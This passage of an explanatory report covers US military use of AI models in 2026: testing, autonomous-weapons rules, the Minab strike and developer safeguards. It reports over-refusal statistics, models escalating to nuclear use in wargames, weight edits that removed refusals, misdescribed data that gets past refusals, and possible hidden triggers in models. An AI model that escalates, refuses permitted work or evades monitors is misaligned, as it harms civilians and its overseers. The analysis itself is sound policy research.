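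Federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and they reported more than 3,000 uses for 2025. But *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) points out that the requirement exempts the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national security uses. Auditors have also found mistakes and omissions in the inventories of agencies that do have to report.

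Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for AI writing in government documents, a method that needs no cooperation from the government. They ran 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese official sources through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The program flagged almost nothing in the baseline documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average share of flagged text was about 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones.

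In the American sample, the Army journal *Military Review* had the highest figure for AI writing, 10%. White House science office releases and AI-related documents in the *Federal Register*, where agencies publish their rules, showed no sign of it. In China, the internet regulator that writes many of the country's AI rules had one of the highest figures, 13%.

The contrast is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak. The White House sample for 2026 contained only five documents. *Military Review* publishes essays, so AI writing there shows little about how the Army makes decisions. Detection programs make mistakes and writers can evade them, and Pangram has had little independent testing on Chinese text. Pangram also helped fund the study.

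The method's main advantage is that a journalist or a university can repeat it every month, and a sudden rise at one agency would be a good reason to ask questions or check its inventory. It can't yet reliably identify which model someone used, so it would not distinguish an approved government service from an employee's personal account. It also detects only writing that an agency publishes, so it could miss an agency's use of a model to rank thousands of benefit claims.

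## Testing whether a model is reliable enough for military work

Like civilian agencies, the military has to test a model's answers for itself. It has to test the model separately on each task, because a mistake that an analyst would easily correct in one task could kill people in another.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust and controllable. A reliable system does what it should under given conditions. A robust one keeps performing when conditions change, even in ways its makers didn't plan for. A controllable one lets people monitor the results and correct them. The memorandum sets no acceptable error rate, and no single rate would suit every task.

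| Task | A typical mistake | Who can catch it | What a test needs to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | The summary leaves out a doubt or invents a detail | An analyst who reads the original reports | Errors on realistic files, including outdated and false ones |
| Planning | The plan rests on a wrong assumption about distance, fuel or the enemy | Staff officers, if they have hours or days | Whether the plan changes when someone repeats or rewords the question |
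| Proposing targets | The model lists a civilian building as a military one | The person approving the strike, given time and independent information | Wrong proposals, and how many of them reviewers approve |
| Selecting and engaging targets | The weapon attacks the wrong object | Possibly nobody, once the weapon is active | Wrong attacks under realistic conditions, including jamming and deception |

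Testing a model alone isn't enough to predict how many wrong strikes a commander should expect, because that also depends on how well people review its proposals. If a model proposes 1,000 targets and is 98% accurate, 20 of them are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes let two through, while hurried reviewers who catch half let ten through. A system that attacks without review hits all 20.

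It also takes many trials to show that a dangerous error is rare. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of one in 1,000, that chance falls below 5% only after about 3,000 trials. So testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. The trials would also have to resemble combat.

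### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets by itself.

Designers have to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A commander could do this by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon, without approving every attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

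The testing rules require testers to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Testers must check the system again after a significant change. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive them.

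These rules leave out much of what frontier models do for the military. Cyber weapons are exempt, although Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations. A model that only proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because a person still decides whether to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, since the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software. This change would help bring fully automated targeting software under the rules, but software that waits for a person's approval would still fall outside the definition, even if the approval is rushed.

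The 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. On July 24, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text seems to be the latest public one.

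Senator Ruben Gallego worries that a rushed revision could weaken Directive 3000.09. In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any change that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon could not rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own directive, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a first step towards such a law. An existing law, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, already requires the defense secretary to notify Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive.

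### Knowing the rules of war, and refusing to discuss it

A model's knowledge of the rules is the easiest thing to test. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. Language models wrote the questions from the official texts, and people checked them. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4%, while the weakest got about 81%.

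One question describes an attack likely to kill or injure 15 civilians and asks for the main constraint. The correct answer is that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. In a real operation, someone first has to work out how many civilians are there and how much the target matters. A model could score 100% on this test and still mistake a school for a barracks. The models tested were also fairly old by the time the results appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models know.

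A model can also fail by refusing to answer. Safeguards for the general public may block questions that soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask, such as those about explosives, terrorist tactics or attacking a position. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions from US Army veterans, who were asked to write realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe.

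| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 1.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

A deflection is a vague answer or a change of subject. The remaining responses were blank or said that the model lacked the information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank response 12.8% of the time, probably because a separate filter blocked the answer.

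These rates don't show how often a soldier would be refused in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions likely to cause a refusal. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. They tested public models, and Anthropic advertises that Claude Gov refuses less. Still, an agency choosing between the public versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for this work would get very different results.

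By contrast, refusals were rare in the multiple-choice test. Asking which rule applies to an attack is much less likely to trigger a safeguard than asking how to carry one out. Johns and colleagues found that the few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they should treat detainees.

A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere if there is time, but may not notice a confident wrong answer. A low refusal rate is therefore useful only if the extra answers are correct, and FitzGerald and colleagues' refusal rates don't measure correctness.

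### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) also tested how language models make decisions, by putting them in charge of invented countries in a wargame. The models it tested are now several generations old. Most of them escalated, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

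In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

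At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation, and the simulation's random accidents raised it to the maximum. No model made a concession, even when losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without an explicit deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline might have concluded that it was too passive to be dangerous. But the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

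The game's rules make the 95% figure much less alarming. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. One leader's profile described a risk-taker who loved dramatic gestures, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Real leaders face consequences that a score does not measure, and they have advisers, allies and the option to wait. Payne had no human players for comparison and acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

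*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design with far more data. The team wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

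Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats and use together ranged from 8% of choices for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Payne's result differs partly because his games gave models many more chances to use nuclear weapons, with an average of about 31 individual choices per game. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its choices, just under half of such games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap, up to Payne's 95%, probably comes from the models and the way his game rewarded escalation.

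Inconsistency is the more worrying result for military users. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once could not tell that asking again might produce a completely different recommendation.

However, a model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. Jensen and colleagues also found that changing which country the model advised affected its choices more than adding sentences about a threat to that country's survival. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

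*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Allied officers working in different languages could therefore get different advice from the same model.

These experiments can reveal weaknesses that a military tester should look for, such as sensitivity to deadlines, wording or chance. They cannot predict how likely a real headquarters is to escalate, because it would give the model its own instructions, documents and software, and its officers could reject the model's advice. A better test would give experienced officers the same crisis with and without the model and compare their decisions. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) came closer to this by comparing models with national security experts in a US–China wargame. They found that the models could be more aggressive than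 the experts, but did not test how experts decide with a model's help.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

Maven, the targeting system that Palantir now supplies to the Pentagon, grew out of the project Google left in 2018. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and prioritise targets. In March 2026, the Pentagon made it a formal programme with long-term funding. CSIS notes that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or coordinating thousands of drones.

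Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran that began on February 28, or about one every 86 seconds on average, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Reviewers may have had much longer to consider each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have approved some targets before the war. But the pace shows that human approval is not enough by itself, because reviewers also need time to check the evidence.

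On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They reportedly killed at least 150 people, including at least 123 children.

Press accounts attribute the strike on an Iranian school to several failures. Newsweek reports that US officials pointed to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. A Bloomberg investigation, based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, also mentions old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's findings in an openly partisan newsletter. The headline overstates AI's role, since the investigators reportedly named it as one contributing factor among several.

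Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if over-reliance on AI contributed to the deaths. Software can accurately process an old record that describes a building as military, and staff can then trust the result without checking whether the building has changed. Testing Maven only on current, correct records would not reveal this problem. Testers could include outdated records and count how many the staff notice while working at wartime speed.

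The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. On July 13, members of Congress called for the investigation's results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by November 26. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed or whether more human analysts would have prevented the strike.

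Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the company did not know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Anthropic cannot see how the military uses the copies it supplies. Amodei added that its use there would not have breached Anthropic's limits, because a person makes the final decision. Anthropic's ban covered weapons that attack without a person's decision, so it did not prevent a person from approving a bad target that Claude had helped find.

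### Who should judge whether the technology is ready

Anthropic argues for that ban largely on grounds of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might eventually be critical for national defence and supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, but he objected to using today's models to select and attack targets without any human involvement.

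The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues measured supports this view, at least for language models making complex judgments. A weapon that might choose differently on a second attempt is hard to test and hard for a commander to predict. But answering nuclear strategy questions is a very different task from recognising a tank. Amodei's statement doesn't include an error rate for a weapon or a threshold at which a model would become reliable enough. It also concerns frontier AI, so it doesn't show that a small vision system trained to recognise a few kinds of vehicle would be too unreliable.

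The opposing view is that the military should judge for itself whether a model is reliable enough. Officers know the mission, the enemy and the alternatives, and they can test a model on classified tasks that its developer never sees. Under the 2026 memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use, and agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system troops depend on. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put troops and civilians at risk.

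Waiting also has military disadvantages. Most drones need a constant link to an operator and become useless when the enemy jams it. An attack with a single small drone can require three to six people, according to CSIS. CSIS also warns that Russia is learning from autonomous systems in combat while the United States deliberates, but its evidence on Russia's progress is mixed. It describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" but also says nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish.

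The Pentagon has chosen to move quickly on autonomous systems. Its budget request for the group that buys and develops them rose from $225 million to roughly $54 billion for the 2027 fiscal year. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo issued two months after his proposal set deadlines for establishing the command.

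The military has the authority to choose its weapons, but their reliability still has to be tested. A good test requires the developer's knowledge of its model and the military's knowledge of how trained troops would perform with it. The test should also compare the system with the people or older weapons it would replace, since human crews make fatal mistakes too. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but by late February the Pentagon had not accepted.

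The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. They only have to publish these methods "where appropriate", so the public may never learn what error rate the Pentagon considers acceptable.

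## Running models on military and classified networks

Tests before deployment can't show what troops will later ask of a model, or how it will handle a problem that nobody thought to test. Someone has to monitor the model in use, and who can do that depends largely on how the military gets it. The developer may hand over a copy, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, or run the model as a service, which is how OpenAI describes its classified work. The military may also download an open-weight model and run it without a supplier.

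### Handing over a copy

Once Anthropic has delivered Claude Gov, it cannot monitor or interfere with the Pentagon's use of the model, so the limits on use exist only in the contract. The government no longer disputed this when the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27, 2026.

In a March 2 memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. The court found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do that.

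A copy that no outsider can change appeals to the military because the model a unit tested in May is the same one it uses in June. But any faults also remain until Anthropic trains a replacement and the Pentagon accepts it. The acceptance tests use prompts that resemble real work and compare the model's behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise these tests, and the Pentagon decides when a new model goes into service.

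It isn't publicly known whether the Pentagon or its contractors read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring tool records. Anthropic can learn about a particular use only if someone tells it. One of its executives raised a military operation with a software vendor, and the Pentagon later cited this as a reason to distrust the company. Amodei had already confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that operation.

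Only the customer can stop using its copy of a model, and even then it may struggle to stop quickly. President Trump's order of February 27 gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a March report in the Wall Street Journal that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models in late April. Claude was part of Maven by then, and replacing a model that staff rely on every day takes time.

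### A service that the developer runs

Under its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff. It also promised not to supply versions without safety training. According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

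OpenAI claims that this design lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. These prohibit mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

#### What classifiers and cleared staff could detect

Some forbidden requests are easy to recognise because their wording makes the purpose clear, such as a request for a list of everyone in an American city who holds certain political views. If OpenAI keeps records of earlier requests, a classifier could also detect suspicious patterns. For example, thousands of identically worded requests an hour, each asking only for map coordinates, would suggest that software is acting on the answers without a person reading them.

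Many other forbidden uses look exactly like permitted ones. In a leaked memo to staff, for which he later apologised (Fortune, 2026), Amodei described safeguards of this kind in military work as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* gives the technical reasons. A model cannot determine whether a person will review its answer, whether the data comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether the people who supplied it agreed to its use. A user can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data.

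The percentages are a guess, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose an analyst gives the model a list of 10,000 phone calls, with a code in place of each number, and asks who is at the centre of the network. The request would be the same for a militant group abroad and a protest movement in Ohio, so no classifier could distinguish the two cases using only the text.

Cleared staff, such as engineers working beside a unit, can help because they may know things that aren't in the request, including where the unit's data comes from and who reads the answers. But a clearance doesn't give them access to every secret programme. Under the contract amendment of February 27, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, the engineers' job is to help government staff install and use the system. They can be sent as far as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. They may notice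 some misuse while doing this work, but inspecting for it isn't their job.

Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the plan, that OpenAI also wanted researchers with security clearances who could track how the military uses its technology. These researchers would come closer to providing real oversight if the Pentagon lets them see enough of that use.

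Secrecy also limits what anyone can do after noticing a breach. An employee with clearance can't describe a classified operation in public, and may not be allowed to describe it to an OpenAI executive who lacks the right clearance. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon violates it, but the people deciding might have to do so without knowing the details.

OpenAI defends its design partly by arguing that other developers reduced their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. That is a fair description of Claude Gov, so Amodei's criticism applies at least as much to Anthropic's own arrangement, in which the company had no technical means of detecting a breach. A safeguard that catches one misuse in five is better than none, as long as nobody assumes it catches every case.

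Who runs the safeguard also matters, because a contractor that earns money from military use of a model has little reason to block that use. According to Amodei's memo, Palantir had offered both companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei thought Palantir saw the classifier as a way to placate unhappy employees.

#### Why a cloud-only rule doesn't keep a model out of a weapon

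OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons need a model that runs "at the edge", on a device such as a drone instead of in a data centre. This is partly right, because a cloud-only model can't guide a drone through the last seconds of an attack if enemy jamming has cut the drone's link.

But many of the decisions behind a strike come earlier. At a headquarters, for example, the cloud model might read 500 sensor reports and list ten likely missile launchers. Other software then sends the ten locations to drones, which use their own small vision systems to find and attack the vehicles. OpenAI's model has chosen the targets without leaving the data centre. An officer might check the list before the drones take off, or the software might forward it automatically. The requests that reach OpenAI's servers could be identical in both cases.

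The cloud-only rule limits where the model runs, but not what other machines do with its answers. A drone with a working link could send pictures to the cloud and receive instructions in flight. Preventing such uses depends on the contract's separate wording about autonomous weapons and on someone noticing a violation.

#### Who can switch it off

OpenAI mentions ending the contract as its remedy for a breach, but doesn't mention a switch to turn the model off during an operation. A developer that can update a classifier could still presumably make it block far more than before. Michael's fear that a supplier might interfere in the middle of a war therefore applies more to OpenAI's design than to Claude Gov.

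Trump's June memorandum on national security AI requires agencies to rule out that kind of interference. The Pentagon could comply by keeping a second model ready or by requiring its approval for every change to the safeguards. Requiring approval would remove much of the control that OpenAI says it kept.

#### What has happened since

There is little public evidence of how OpenAI's arrangement works in practice. In early March, Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". The technical details were meant to be settled during a three-month implementation period. So at least part of what OpenAI described in February was still only planned.

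In September, The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents. The February 27 amendment contains a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted everything under the heading, so the document doesn't show who does the overseeing or what they can see. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section. That is weak evidence of a difference, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks.

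Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have published any count of blocked requests or reported breaches. The lack of published counts is consistent with the Pentagon having respected every limit, but also with the safeguards having missed a serious violation.

Google's agreement shows that the company running a service may not have full control of its safeguards. On April 27, 2026, Google signed a deal for classified work that includes API access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If that report is right, Google maintains the filters but the government can have them loosened. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety settings. It isn't public whether Google's staff can see the classified requests.

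### Running open weights

A military that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to negotiate its use with a supplier. Only the military sees the requests, it sets the safeguards, and no supplier can withdraw the model. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights give a government the most control because it no longer depends on a vendor's policies, finances or cleared staff.

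The best open models are still some months behind the frontier, though Grogan thinks they have caught up. As Grogan acknowledges, the leading open reasoning models come mostly from China. This is awkward for the Pentagon, whose specialists can examine a Chinese model's weights but can't work out from them how the model will respond to every input.

One of the clearest documented examples of military interest in open weights comes from China. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce them against people who already had the weights. The paper describing ChatBIT doesn't show that Chinese forces ever used it in operations. Days after the report, Meta said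 it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors.

Whoever holds the weights can also undo a developer's safety training. FitzGerald and colleagues, who measured how often public models refuse soldiers' questions, changed the weights of a military version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suppress refusals. The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2% on average.

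That experiment also shows a gap in OpenAI's cloud-only promise, which covers only the models the company supplies under the Pentagon agreement. Anyone can run gpt-oss-20b on a good laptop in the field, without OpenAI's classifiers or security-cleared staff.

Independence from the developer also has drawbacks for the military. If the model makes a dangerous mistake, the military's own specialists have to find the cause, retrain the model and test it again. Paying a company for support would make the military dependent on a supplier again, though one that is easier to replace. An enemy can also download the same model and spend months learning how to fool it. With a hosted model, the enemy would have to experiment through an account, where the developer might notice.

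In May 2026, Michael described open-source AI as "a new effort" at the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In the published remarks, he did not name any open models or say what they would be used for.

### Live control and influence through training

A developer has live control if it can see, block or stop a use while it is happening. Without live control, it can still influence a model through training, but only before anyone uses the model and in the same way for every user of that version. The table compares what a developer can do in each arrangement.

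| What the developer wants to do | Copy handed over | Service run by the developer | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a forbidden use | Only if someone reports it | Sometimes, through classifiers and cleared staff | Only if someone reports it |
| Block a new kind of harmful request | Train a new model, which the customer may decline | Update a classifier | Publish a new model, which users may ignore |
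| Stop serving one customer | Refuse to supply future models | End the service | Impossible once the customer has a copy |
| Shape the model's usual behaviour | Through training | Through training and classifiers | Through training, until someone retrains the copy |

A model trained to refuse to plan an attack on a hospital may still plan one if the file it is given mislabels the hospital as a barracks. The developer can't correct the model in the field, so it has to anticipate such problems before delivery.

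The next version gives the developer another chance to change how the model behaves, but only if the customer adopts it. If Anthropic trained a future Claude Gov to refuse more requests, the Pentagon could test it and decide to keep the old one. The developer has the most influence when the new model is so much better that the customer will accept some unwelcome refusals to get it.

Once it was clear that Anthropic couldn't interfere with deployed models, the Pentagon still worried that the company might train hidden behaviour into a future one. The Pentagon's tests use realistic prompts, which would reveal a general change in behaviour but might miss a response to one rare trigger. The court pointed out that many technology suppliers could attempt the same thing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon controls when each new version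 enters service.

The Pentagon can influence training too. Its 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allowed it to share test data and briefings on missions and threats, partly to refine the companies' models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies were to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work.

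Accounts differ on how far the Pentagon tried to shape OpenAI's models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of the released documents contains a clause asking for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the final contract does not include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours.

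A separate paper signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number. The government redacted the matching passage in the February 27 version, so outsiders can't settle the question. The draft at least shows what the Pentagon wanted. If a model were trained to refuse less, OpenAI's classifiers and staff would have to catch more of the misuse, including the kinds they are least able to recognise.

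### GenAI.mil and the eight-firm agreements

Most military users use these models on an unclassified network. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It launched with Google's Gemini and handles data up to Impact Level 5. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Defense Secretary Hegseth told staff to use AI "every single day".

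GenAI.mil gained users quickly. The War Department reported over 1.3 million after five months, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million in early July. But the first 1.3 million users had entered only "tens of millions" of prompts. Even 90 million prompts would average about 70 per user over those five months, or roughly one every two days. Many people had evidently tried the platform without making it part of their daily work.

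On February 9, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would join the platform. It became available on August 31, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Grok became available the same day. If new versions take as long to approve, military users will often be using older models than the public.

Claude was also due to join GenAI.mil, but the dispute over limits on its use prevented this (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

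Gemini on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, can check its answers against Google Search, which the War Department says greatly reduces the risk of invented information. A model on a classified network cut off from the internet has to rely on its training and on whatever documents the military has loaded onto the network, some of which may be outdated.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of Grok) and Reflection (a start-up backed by Nvidia). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as suppliers of infrastructure.

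The announcement left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the safeguards. It did not specify who would run each model, who could read the requests or when the models would be available. Some companies were still finalising details. It was unclear which companies already had permission to operate on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

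Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the agreements. Kahn argued that users who can compare several models learn more quickly where each one fails. They will also need training to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Comparison helps most when the models make different mistakes, but models given the same outdated file may all produce the same wrong answer.

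Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one fails or withdraws, which Michael gave as a reason for the agreements. Having alternatives also weakens each developer's threat to leave. If OpenAI ended its contract over a breach, the Pentagon could move the work to Gemini, Grok or an open model, and the forbidden use might continue with fewer safeguards. A developer has more leverage when its model can do something the others can't. In May, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Claude Mythos for its hacking abilities, even though the administration had ordered agencies to drop Anthropic.

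## Writing limits on military use into policies and contracts

A developer that can't see or stop a use of its model can rely only on its written terms. In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove any terms stricter than the law. Defense Secretary Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. This wording lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose and prevents the developer from adding its own limits.

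### The case for "any lawful use", and against it

Hegseth's main argument is speed. In the memorandum, he treats military AI as a race and judges that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite behave as intended. He also calls for troops to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon would struggle to meet that deadline if it had to negotiate a list of forbidden uses with each company every time. A single rule is also simpler for the people using the models. Without one, an officer who uses both Gemini and ChatGPT would have to know two companies' policies as well as the law of war.

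Defense One (2026) read the clause as holding AI to the legal standard that governs all use of force, rather than a higher one specific to AI. That standard still limits how militaries can use AI, because the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whether or not AI helped plan them.

But the Pentagon has a large say in what counts as lawful. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", and that any dispute comes months or years later. The Pentagon also writes some of the relevant rules itself. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is a directive, which it can rewrite, and Hegseth's memorandum creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that don't come from statute.

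Hegseth also wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. If so, it would apply to a classifier that blocks lawful military requests.

### What each developer agreed to

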